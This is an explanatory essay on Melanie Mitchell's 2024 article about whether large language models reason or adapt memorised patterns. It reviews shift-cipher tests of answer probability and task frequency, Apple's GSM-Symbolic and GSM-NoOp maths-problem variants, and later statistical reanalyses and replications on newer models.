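# Melanie Mitchell's "The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up" (October 2024) and the evidence it weighs

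## What Mitchell's article asks and what it concludes

*The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (21 October 2024) is a newsletter article about whether large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve problems by reasoning or by adapting solutions from their training text. Its author, Melanie Mitchell, is a computer scientist and cognitive scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She began her career working on analogy puzzles in Douglas Hofstadter's research group and has spent much of the time since ChatGPT's release asking how to tell what such systems can do.

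The article opens with two claims by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In May 2024, *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) presented a model that "can reason across audio, vision, and text in real time". On 12 September, the company released an early version of o1, which the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) described as trained "to perform complex reasoning". o1 had achieved record scores on several hard tests. Mitchell asks what such scores are evidence of.

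### From predicting text to "reasoning models"

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI counts 24 tokens in a seventeen-word English greeting. During training, the model receives text with the end missing and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Mitchell's example, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The words "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion weights. Further training, much of it on people's judgements of which reply is better, turns the model into a chatbot.

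None of this is designed to teach reasoning, but something that looks like reasoning can still appear. In OpenAI's October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company's researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled asking GPT-3 in 2021 how many kilos of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilos a bag. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo told it to think first, it wrote that the morning came to 203 kilos and the afternoon to 119, and gave the correct total of 322. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. One plausible reason it helps is that each step the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step, so the 203 and the 119 are already there when it produces the total.

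Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of this "think step by step" trick. The difference is that OpenAI trained o1's chains of thought with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. According to Mitchell's March 2025 column in *Science*, excerpted in *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025), some chains run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of which the user never sees.

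### What Mitchell means by reasoning

Mitchell takes the question and her definition of reasoning from her earlier article, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, which had appeared by 12 September 2023, when a blogger quoted it in a post with the same title. There, "reasoning" is an umbrella term for deduction (working out what follows from given premises), induction (generalising from cases), abduction (finding the likeliest explanation), analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. Reasoning often involves several steps of inference, and people typically take it to require abstraction, meaning that the ability to reason extends beyond any particular example.

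Her example is addition. Someone who can reason about addition can work out 23 + 37 or any other sum, and after learning about number bases can soon add in a base other than ten, because the method doesn't depend on particular numbers. You add the right-hand column, and if the total reaches the base, you write down what is left over and carry one. In base ten, 3 + 7 makes one ten with nothing left over, so you write 0, carry 1 and get 60. In base eight, where you carry at eight instead of ten, 3 + 7 makes one eight with two left over, so you write 2, carry 1 and get 62. Someone who had only memorised that 23 and 37 make 60 would get the base-eight sum wrong.

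OpenAI's researchers have used the word "reasoning" differently. In the October talk, Parascandolo suggested that reasoning, in a very general sense, is the ability to turn thinking time into better performance. A model that retrieves half-remembered solutions, and gets better at fitting them to the problem the longer it writes, would be reasoning by this definition but not by Mitchell's. OpenAI's finding that o1 becomes more accurate with more computation per question therefore supports the company's claim in its own sense of the word, but doesn't show whether o1 reasons in Mitchell's sense.

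Mitchell has since given memorisation a larger role in her account of reasoning. In the *Science* column, as quoted in *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs*, she wrote that people rely on memorised steps, rules of thumb and analogies to past solutions, and only sometimes on "genuine deductive logic". If so, memorised patterns in a model don't by themselves show that it isn't reasoning. To judge that, we need to know whether its methods still work on unfamiliar problems.

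### Two explanations of a good score

LLMs may score highly on reasoning benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) because they have acquired abstract methods. Alternatively, the benchmark problems may resemble or even duplicate problems in the training data, and the models may have memorised solution patterns that they can adapt. Both explanations predict high scores, so we can't tell from a benchmark score which is right.

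If a model has an abstract method for solving a problem, changing the names, numbers or wording shouldn't affect its accuracy. If it depends on memorised patterns, its accuracy should fall, most of all on versions that are rare in the training data. Robustness tests use this difference to distinguish the two possibilities. The test designer has to keep the required reasoning the same while making the problem less likely to have appeared in training.

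Mitchell's 2023 article describes a test in which Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what snippets of Python code would print. They then asked the same about "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that its lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0. A human programmer would presumably adapt with little trouble, but GPT-4 was very accurate on Python and much less accurate on ThonPy. It showed a similar gap between ordinary chess and a version in which knights and bishops swap starting places. Its accuracy on the altered tasks was still often better than chance, and Wu and colleagues concluded that memorisation and reasoning can coexist "in a continuum". That seems the right way to read most results of this kind, which indicate how much a model depends on familiar material but rarely show that it does nothing else.

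In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell drew on psychology's distinction between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by reciting a memorised textbook solution, or can have the competence and still freeze in the exam. A model could likewise have the right method but answer wrongly because it makes an error in a long calculation or because the new wording is ambiguous. A fall in accuracy is therefore evidence against abstract reasoning only if the altered problem is no harder for someone who has the method, and the obvious way to check that is to give the problem to people as well.

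Success is also ambiguous, because the supposedly new version may have been in the training data. In the same interview, Mitchell said she didn't know how to talk about transfer to new areas for a model "trained on everything", especially in mathematics.

### Why the answer matters

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, in a passage she repeats in 2024, Mitchell argues that robust general reasoning in LLMs would strengthen the claim that they are an important step towards trustworthy general intelligence. If they rely mainly on memorisation and pattern-matching, she writes, their abilities will not generalise, and "we can't trust them" on out-of-distribution tasks, which differ substantially from anything in the training data.

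In practice, a user seldom knows which problems those are. Mitchell's earlier article cites a test that Horace He, then an undergraduate at Cornell, posted on Twitter. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and none out of ten published afterwards. The sample is tiny, and the later problems may have been harder. Still, anyone who had seen only the first ten results would have badly overestimated the model.

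### The three papers and Mitchell's verdict

Mitchell reviews three papers that look for this kind of dependence. *Embers of Autoregression*, by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, tests whether training on next-token prediction makes models worse at simple word and cipher tasks when the answer is improbable text or the task is rare. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, by Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy, uses one family of ciphers to examine how far memorisation, probability and error-prone step-by-step work each explain models' performance with a chain of thought. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, changes names and numbers in school maths problems, or adds irrelevant statements, and measures the effect on accuracy.

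The Apple paper had appeared a couple of weeks earlier, and people were already arguing about it. Sceptics took it as proof that LLM reasoning was an illusion. Defenders replied that better prompts might improve the models' results. Mitchell thinks the defenders were applying a double standard, because when models did well on the original problems without special prompts, many people cited this as proof of reasoning and asked for no further tests. She concedes that the Apple researchers tested no humans, and she guesses that many people would also make mistakes on the altered problems, though perhaps they could avoid them by deliberating carefully.

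Mitchell concludes that "there's no consensus about the conclusion". She writes that many papers demonstrate what looks like sophisticated reasoning in LLMs, but that there is also a lot of evidence that the models aren't reasoning abstractly or robustly, and that they often rely too much on memorised patterns and so make mistakes on out-of-distribution problems. Her wording leans towards the sceptical side, since she describes the successes as only looking like reasoning but treats the failures as evidence. Still, she does not say that language models cannot reason, and her claim is about how dependable they are.

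Mitchell asks for more controlled experiments that go well beyond reporting accuracy. In the Quanta Magazine interview, she explained the idea with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst hid the questioner from Hans, the right answers stopped, because the horse had been reading people's faces. Testing Hans on more sums would not have revealed this as long as he could see the questioner.

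### Did OpenAI train o1 on people's reasoning?

Mitchell is undecided about o1. She writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the weaknesses she describes will "doom" its approach. In the same sentence, she says that o1 "was directly trained on people's reasoning traces", a claim that OpenAI's public account doesn't support.

OpenAI's announcement attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own chain of thought, and mentions no reasoning written by people. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method the same way but notes that the exact details are not public. In the October talk, Parascandolo explained that human traces were avoided because people hardly ever write down their inner monologue, so good examples are hard to find. He said the solution was to have the model develop "its own way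 of reasoning" through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI may well have trained o1 on human reasoning at some earlier stage. The system card lists "reasoning data" among the public material used in initial training, alongside data from partner organisations and datasets made in-house, but describes none of it in detail. A later OpenAI statement about the whole o-series, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, also lists information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate" as a source of training data. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Nathan Lambert guessed in September 2024 that the company had paid skilled annotators to write out reasoning paths as starting material. If he was right, Mitchell's remark is partly true.

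OpenAI has not published the training problems, the way it scored attempts, or the raw chains of thought, which it withheld partly for competitive reasons. *o1: a technical primer* describes four procedures that outsiders considered possible. OpenAI might have trained only on successful attempts, scored each step, used the scores to guide a search through possible continuations, or joined wrong attempts to right ones so that the model learned to recover from errors. The primer considers the last unlikely, because OpenAI's researchers reported that o1 had started correcting itself even though they had not built this in.

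The distinction affects how Mitchell's argument applies to o1. If o1 had learned mainly by imitating people's worked solutions, those solutions would be an obvious source of memorised patterns. Reinforcement learning can reward any chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer, including one that no person wrote. This doesn't rule out memorisation, since the model still practises on problems its makers choose and may learn habits that suit only those problems. McCoy and colleagues also think that o1's training probably included a substantial amount of next-word prediction, which is a reason to check o1 for the weaknesses they had found in earlier models.

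## Tests that vary how probable the answer is and how common the task is

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) chose which weaknesses to look for by considering how training a system to predict the next word would affect it when people use it for other tasks. They compare this mismatch to the one behind human back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so walking on two strains the spine. Similarly, a model trained to produce likely text might go wrong on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a cipher.

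### Why likely answers should be easier

Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. In Mitchell's example, a shift of two turns "jazz" into "lcbb", with each z wrapping around to b. To decode the word, you move every letter back two places. "Rot-n" is the cipher with a shift of n, and puzzle forums use Rot-13 to hide spoilers.

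A coded message has exactly one right answer, so it shouldn't matter whether that answer is a likely sentence. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why it might matter to a language model. Choosing the most probable output for a given input amounts to choosing the output for which this product is largest:

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term is the probability of seeing this coded text if the output is the original message. The second is the probability of the output as text, regardless of the input. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first term is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A model has only estimated the first term from examples, and its estimate will probably be slightly above zero for some wrong answers. If one of these is much more probable as text than the right answer, the model can output it instead.

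As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a coded word decodes to "chanted", and a model puts the first term at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", which differs by one letter. If "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence, its product is more than five times as large, and the model wrongly answers "changed". GPT-4 made this mistake on a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

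The same argument predicts that a rare task will be harder than an equally complex common one, because the model has seen fewer examples and so estimates the first term less accurately. Unusual inputs should matter less, since models can often generalise to inputs they haven't seen. The results roughly matched this prediction about inputs. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, but it had a large effect when models had to recall public figures' birthdays, which can't be worked out from a name.

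### Reversed sentences and rare shifts

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar, and then shuffling the words of each new sentence. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

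GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. For decoding Rot-13, the figures were 51% and 13%. In another test, the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely word before encoding it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original sentence more often than the altered one. On Rot-10, where GPT-4 was nearly always wrong, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Under the Bayesian argument, this is the kind of answer to expect from a model that can barely infer from the input what the answer should be.

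*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the longer first version of the paper, reported GPT-4's accuracy at each shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at Rot-1, 76% at Rot-3 and at least 50% at Rot-13, but only 2% at Rot-2 and below 3% at each of the remaining shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large sample of web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

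The published version compares Rot-13 with Rot-12, which is no more complex but over 100 times rarer online. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 decoded Rot-13 significantly better. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it may have used a more general method, but its accuracy still rose sharply at a shift of 13. The other two models, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, scored too close to zero to compare.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy, and from the second letters with 3%. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%. McCoy and colleagues used number sorting as a control. Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as its reverse in web text, whereas ascending and descending order for numbers come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both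 directions (82% and 80%), so sorting backwards was apparently not the problem in itself.

Models read tokens instead of letters, which could make letter puzzles unfair. To check this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and both got over 99% right. Tokens also wouldn't explain why Rot-2 is so much harder than Rot-3.

The effects of task frequency are stronger evidence against abstract reasoning than those of answer probability. Anyone who can count back one or three places can count back two, so it is hard to see how a model with a general method for shift ciphers could score 82%, 2% and 76% on shifts of one, two and three. By contrast, people decoding a message also benefit when the answer is a real sentence, because they notice when a mistake produces a non-word. McCoy and colleagues tested no humans, and acknowledge that people,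 too, sometimes do better on a practised task than on a similar new one. They suspect that people depend less on such practice. They claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do the harder ones.

### Four accounts of an answer with a chain of thought

Most of these tests required an immediate answer. When the researchers let GPT-4 work through ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but both effects remained. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) then considered four possibilities for what a model might be doing when it writes out its steps, each predicting a different pattern of errors.

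| Account | How the model gets its answer | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | It repeats what it absorbed in training | Accuracy is highest at common shifts, above all 13 |
| Probabilistic reasoning | It picks the most probable output given the input | Accuracy is higher when the answer is a likely word |
| Symbolic reasoning | It applies exact rules | Accuracy is 100% at every shift and for every word |
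| Noisy reasoning | It applies the rules, with some chance of error at each step | Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows |

They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode single seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts. The words fell into five groups, ranging from likely ones such as "mariner" and "paywall" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The prompt included a worked example that decoded "fgnl" to "stay" one letter at a time.

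GPT-4 averaged 32% with this prompt, but scored zero for most shifts without the worked steps. The steps helped a great deal, though following exact rules would have produced 100%. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as noisy reasoning would predict if the model can move letters in either direction around the alphabet. Decoding a letter shifted by n places then takes n steps back or 26 − n steps forward, whichever is fewer. For example, you can undo Rot-25 by moving each letter forward one place instead of back 25.

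An illustrative calculation shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose that each one-place step succeeds with probability 0.999, that errors are independent, and that a message has 20 letters. A shift of n then takes 20 × min(n, 26 − n) steps, and all of them have to succeed:

- At n = 1, there are 20 steps, and accuracy is 0.999^20, or about 98%.
- At n = 12, there are 240 steps, and accuracy is about 79%.
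- At n = 13, there are 260 steps, and accuracy is about 77%.

Noise alone would make Rot-13 the hardest shift of all. Instead, accuracy jumped there in all three models, which points to memorisation.

The jump may not be entirely due to memorisation, though. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes moved a letter the right distance in the wrong direction. This gives the wrong letter at most shifts but the right one at 13, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter, so it could account for some of the peak. It couldn't explain the earlier gap between Rot-2 and its neighbours. There is also separate evidence for memorisation, because GPT-4 sometimes reached the right word after writing down wrong letters. With nonsense words, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, this happened in 19 cases out of 100 at Rot-13 and in only one at Rot-4. GPT-4 may have had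 a second, memorised way of getting from coded to decoded text for Rot-13.

Answer probability mattered as well. The paper's headline result is that GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26% for the least likely words to 70% for the most likely. These figures match its detailed results for Rot-13; at Rot-4, the same breakdown gives 8% and 53%. Likely words gained partly because GPT-4 often overrode its own steps. At Rot-13, it wrote a wrong chain and then the right word in 55 cases out of 100. The habit also did damage, since an improbable answer could lose out to a more familiar word even when every step was correct. (Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer is a wider question, which comes up again later.)

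GPT-4 still relied on writing out the letters. When the prompt told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its performance dropped to about the level without a chain of thought. Mistakes in the worked example made little difference. The example seems to have shown GPT-4 what format to use more than how to decode.

Prabhakar and colleagues checked these patterns with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor affects the chance of a correct answer while holding the others fixed. The word's probability, the shift's frequency and the number of steps all had highly significant effects. They conclude that GPT-4's performance reflects "probabilistic, memorization-influenced noisy reasoning".

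This seems a fair description. The results rule out exact rule-following, at least with these prompts, but they are compatible with imperfect reasoning. A model that only retrieved answers would not be expected to get worse with each extra step. The main limitation, which Mitchell raises, is that the study covers a single task. Prabhakar and colleagues chose shift ciphers because, unlike in most tasks, the harder versions are not always the rarer ones. This makes the effects of difficulty and frequency easier to separate, but the result doesn't show how large a part memorisation plays in other tasks, such as a legal argument or a physics problem.

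### The same tests on o1-preview

McCoy and colleagues posted results for o1-preview on 2 October 2024, less than three weeks after its release. Mitchell's article came out later that month but doesn't discuss the results. They repeated only some of the tasks because o1 was expensive to run.

Answer probability still affected o1-preview's accuracy, which ranged on shift ciphers from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Task frequency mattered much less than before. On the original tests, McCoy and colleagues found similar accuracy on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, including the second-letter acronyms that GPT-4 had failed on.

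o1-preview scored close to 100% on some of these tests, so they suspected the tests were too easy to show a difference and made two of them harder. In one, every word to be sorted began with "i", so the first letter was no help, and o1-preview now did substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the other, they compared Rot-13 with Rot-12 on less probable sentences, and o1-preview again did better on Rot-13.

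OpenAI reports the length of o1's hidden chain of thought, which provides another measure of difficulty. For acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters, but used far more tokens on the second. Shift ciphers showed a similar difference, while the other three tasks showed almost none. Using more tokens at equal accuracy is only weak evidence against abstract reasoning, since a person who had memorized one version of a task and had to work out the other would also take longer, but would still be reasoning in Mitchell's sense. The drop in accuracy to 47% is stronger evidence, because the method is the same whatever the message is.

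McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter in two places. Like any language model, o1 may favour likely words when it generates text. It may also weigh up several candidate answers and prefer the one that looks most plausible, which is the wrong choice when the message is nonsense.

### Later models

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests in full on models from 2025 or 2026, although several groups have borrowed parts of them. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) compared English words with nonsense words. At a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded every English text but only 28% of the nonsense ones. At a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English texts and 32% of the nonsense ones. The gap is large, though the percentages are rough because each group had only 25 texts.

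They also tried two reasoning models on a very small scale. QwQ-32B repeatedly treated its decoded nonsense as suspect because it wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1, which they tested on a single nonsense text, also treated its output as suspect but decoded the text correctly. It then failed in all five attempts to encode the text, usually by swapping two neighbouring letters. Treating non-English output as suspect resembles the second bias that McCoy and colleagues proposed for o1, while the swapped letters look more like noise.

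The best evidence of progress comes from *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested models on the likeliest words from Prabhakar and colleagues' set at all 25 shifts. With a simple step-by-step prompt, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got between 94% and 98%, depending on its reasoning effort setting. A model that decodes almost every word at every shift can't just have memorised Rot-13, and this is much closer to the general method that Mitchell's definition requires. But o1-preview had also scored 92% on its most probable sentences, and Chen and colleagues didn't test nonsense words, so we can't tell whether o3-mini has the same weakness.

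*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses shift ciphers to find out which shifts models favour by default, not how accurately they decode. The models have to guess which shift produced a text that gives no real clue.

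## Apple's tests with altered school maths problems

Weaknesses on ciphers such as Rot-12 might matter little in practice, because few people need a chatbot to decode them. School maths is closer to ordinary use, and many papers had cited high scores on GSM8K as evidence that models were good at simple mathematical reasoning. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, GPT-4 and Claude 3 solved around 95% of them. Because the problems are public, they may have been in the models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this by changing the names and numbers in the problems.

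### How the Apple researchers made new problems

Apple's researchers picked 100 problems at random from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template. In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with blanks, and sets a range for each number and conditions that keep the problem solvable. A program then fills in the blanks at random.

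The researchers made 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 problems in all, and arranged them in 50 sets of 100, with one version of every template in each set. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved. They tested 25 models, four from OpenAI and 21 open models, whose weights anyone can download. The open models had at most 27 billion weights each. Each prompt included eight solved problems as examples and an instruction to think step by step.

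The researchers also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. A second clause then takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings it to $18. The GSM-NoOp versions add a statement meant to have no effect on the answer ("no-op" is programmers' slang for an instruction that does nothing).

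The table gives the percentage of problems solved by OpenAI's three strongest models in the study and by Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

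Only the new names and numbers, and the GSM-NoOp statements, are robustness tests in the sense explained earlier. Added clauses make a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score on these longer problems is weaker evidence of memorisation. Even so, o1-preview did notably well on them.

### Did every model do worse?

In Apple's full results, 22 models did worse on GSM-Symbolic, the problems with new names and numbers, and three did better. Scores rose from 93.0% to 94.5% for o1-mini, from 74.0% to 74.6% for the chatbot version of Llama3-8b, and from 61.0% to 74.6% for its base version, which lacked the extra training that makes a chatbot. Mirzadeh and colleagues are therefore not quite right that "the performance of all models drops on GSM-Symbolic", and neither is Mitchell, who reports a decrease "in all cases", though a minimal one for the best models.

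Apple has revised the paper since Mitchell wrote about it in October 2024. But the exception was probably there from the start, because *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2024), a blog post written in early November, already listed Llama3-8b as doing better on the new problems.

Llama3-8b's jump of 13.6 points is probably a mistake. Apple reports exactly the same score, 74.6%, and the same margin of variation for the base and chatbot versions. The largest fall, Gemma-7b's drop from 50.0% to 25.6%, looks doubtful for the same reason, because its chatbot version also scores 25.6%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran both base models again. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, and Gemma-7b hardly changed (48.0% to 47.7%). They suggest that different model versions or small differences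 in the prompts could explain such mismatches, but the repeated figures look to me like copying errors.

Apart from those two, the small models mostly lost a few points and the best ones changed little. The models were also doing more than reciting stored solutions, since a model that could only recite would fail almost every problem with new numbers, and Phi-3-mini solved four in five. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers, so the models were not relying heavily on the exact wording either.

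### How much of the fall is chance?

Each model's original score rests on just 100 problems, and a different 100 of the same difficulty would have given a somewhat different score. To estimate how different, Ivanova and colleagues treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its number of correct answers out of N has this variance:

N × p × (1 − p)

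Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88 of the original 100 problems. Their method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93% for its true accuracy. Its score on the new problems was 82.1%, which is inside that range, so the fall of almost six points could be due to chance.

They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did significantly worse, and Llama3-8b did significantly better. Two of these four results depend on the doubtful figures for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b.

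The formula also explains why scores varied more from set to set as the problems got harder, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of pattern-matching. With 100 problems, the standard deviation is about 2 points for a model that solves 95% of them and 5 points for one that solves half. Scores would spread out this way however the model solved the problems.

But this analysis probably misses some real differences because it treats the original and new problems as unrelated, when every new problem shares a template with an original. Comparing them template by template would detect smaller changes, but Apple had not published the results for individual problems. Ivanova and colleagues also compared seven models together, one from each family, and found weak evidence of a general decline. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time with the largest model from each family,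 and about 8% with the smallest.

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open models themselves, so they could compare results template by template. Nineteen did worse on the new problems, and for eight of them the change was statistically significant. But 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average even if there were no real differences. After they corrected for this, only Phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

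Nineteen falls out of twenty still seems like too many to be chance. The falls aren't independent, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same 100 original problems. Even so, small models from 2024 most likely did slightly worse on the new problems, by amounts that are hard to measure for any one model.

### Larger numbers

A real decline doesn't have to come from memorisation, because the new problems may be harder. In the template based on Sophie's toys, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. Those values were 62 and 14 in the original problem, so the template can't generate it.

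Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in additions of different lengths, then used those error rates to estimate each model's chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with Apple's number ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, though it comes from only one template. For the chatbot version of Llama3-8b, the gap was less than one point.

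Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems use larger numbers across the whole set. Eight models showed a significant fall in performance, but in four of them the fall was no longer significant after adjusting for the size of the numbers. Phi-2's fall remained after this adjustment but disappeared when the model wrote a short Python program and left the calculation to the computer, so its difficulty seems to have been more with arithmetic than with working out what to calculate. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the falls in two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, except that the models were reproducing patterns from their training.

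Mirzadeh and colleagues doubt that arithmetic errors explain much of the drop in accuracy. They checked the calculations that the chatbot version of Gemma2-9b wrote in its answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K, 98.3% on the new problems, and 97.1% on problems with two added clauses. At that last rate, the arithmetic in even a ten-calculation problem would all be correct about 75% of the time, but the model solved only 41.8% of the problems with two added clauses. Most of its mistakes on them must have come from choosing the wrong calculations. The argument is good for these harder problems but weaker for the small drops on the ordinary ones, where slightly more arithmetic errors could account for one or two percentage points.

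Whether arithmetic errors count as failures of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Ivanova and colleagues think they don't, because turning the text into a series of operations takes reasoning, while carrying out the operations is mechanical. By Mitchell's definition, however, they may count, because a model that adds badly when the numbers are larger may lack an abstract method of addition.

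*MathRobust-LV* avoids this difficulty by changing names and contexts while keeping the numerical structure and the answers.

That study, *MathRobust-LV* (2025), tested 34 models on reworded high-school problems. Accuracy fell by 9–11% for the smaller models, and stronger models also lost some accuracy. Larger numbers can't explain these drops, so wording seems to matter somewhat.

### Apple's reply to the statisticians

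In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the comparison with a weighted coin. A pupil who can do every primary-school question and no secondary-school ones will score 50% on a test with ten of each, but it would be misleading to say that the pupil has an even chance on every question. Similarly, they argue, a true reasoner should solve either every version of a problem or none when only the names change, but Gemma2-9b solved some versions of the same problem and failed others.

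They leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions, and acknowledge that they should have stated their own more clearly. Their standard reasonably describes an ideal reasoner, and the models clearly fall short of it. But a model can be inconsistent without having memorised the problems. A model that had memorised the originals should do better on them than on the new versions, whereas a merely careless model would do worse on some new versions and better on others. To tell these apart, you still need to know whether the average fell, which is what the statisticians were asking.

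The 2026 re-analysis covers no OpenAI models, no models newer than those in Apple's study and no models with 30 billion weights or more. It also leaves out GSM-NoOp, where Apple's evidence is much stronger.

### Statements that should make no difference

In the best-known GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday, he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of a kiwi doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

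GPT-4o scored 31.9 points lower on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems, o1-preview 18.6 points lower and Phi-3-mini 67 points lower. Ivanova and colleagues found a statistically significant drop for all 25 models, and considered these results the most interesting for the debate about reasoning and pattern-matching.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, perhaps because similar statements in their training data required subtraction. For instance, models often treated "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. If this is right, models depend on familiar patterns in the way Mitchell describes, and o1's training reduced that dependence but did not remove it.

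### Were the statements really irrelevant?

A more charitable explanation is that people usually mention a detail because it matters, so a solver might reasonably assume that Oliver's small kiwis don't count. In March 2026, independent researchers tested this idea on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write a distracting statement for each of 1,000 altered problems, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy on these fell by about as much as in Apple's study.

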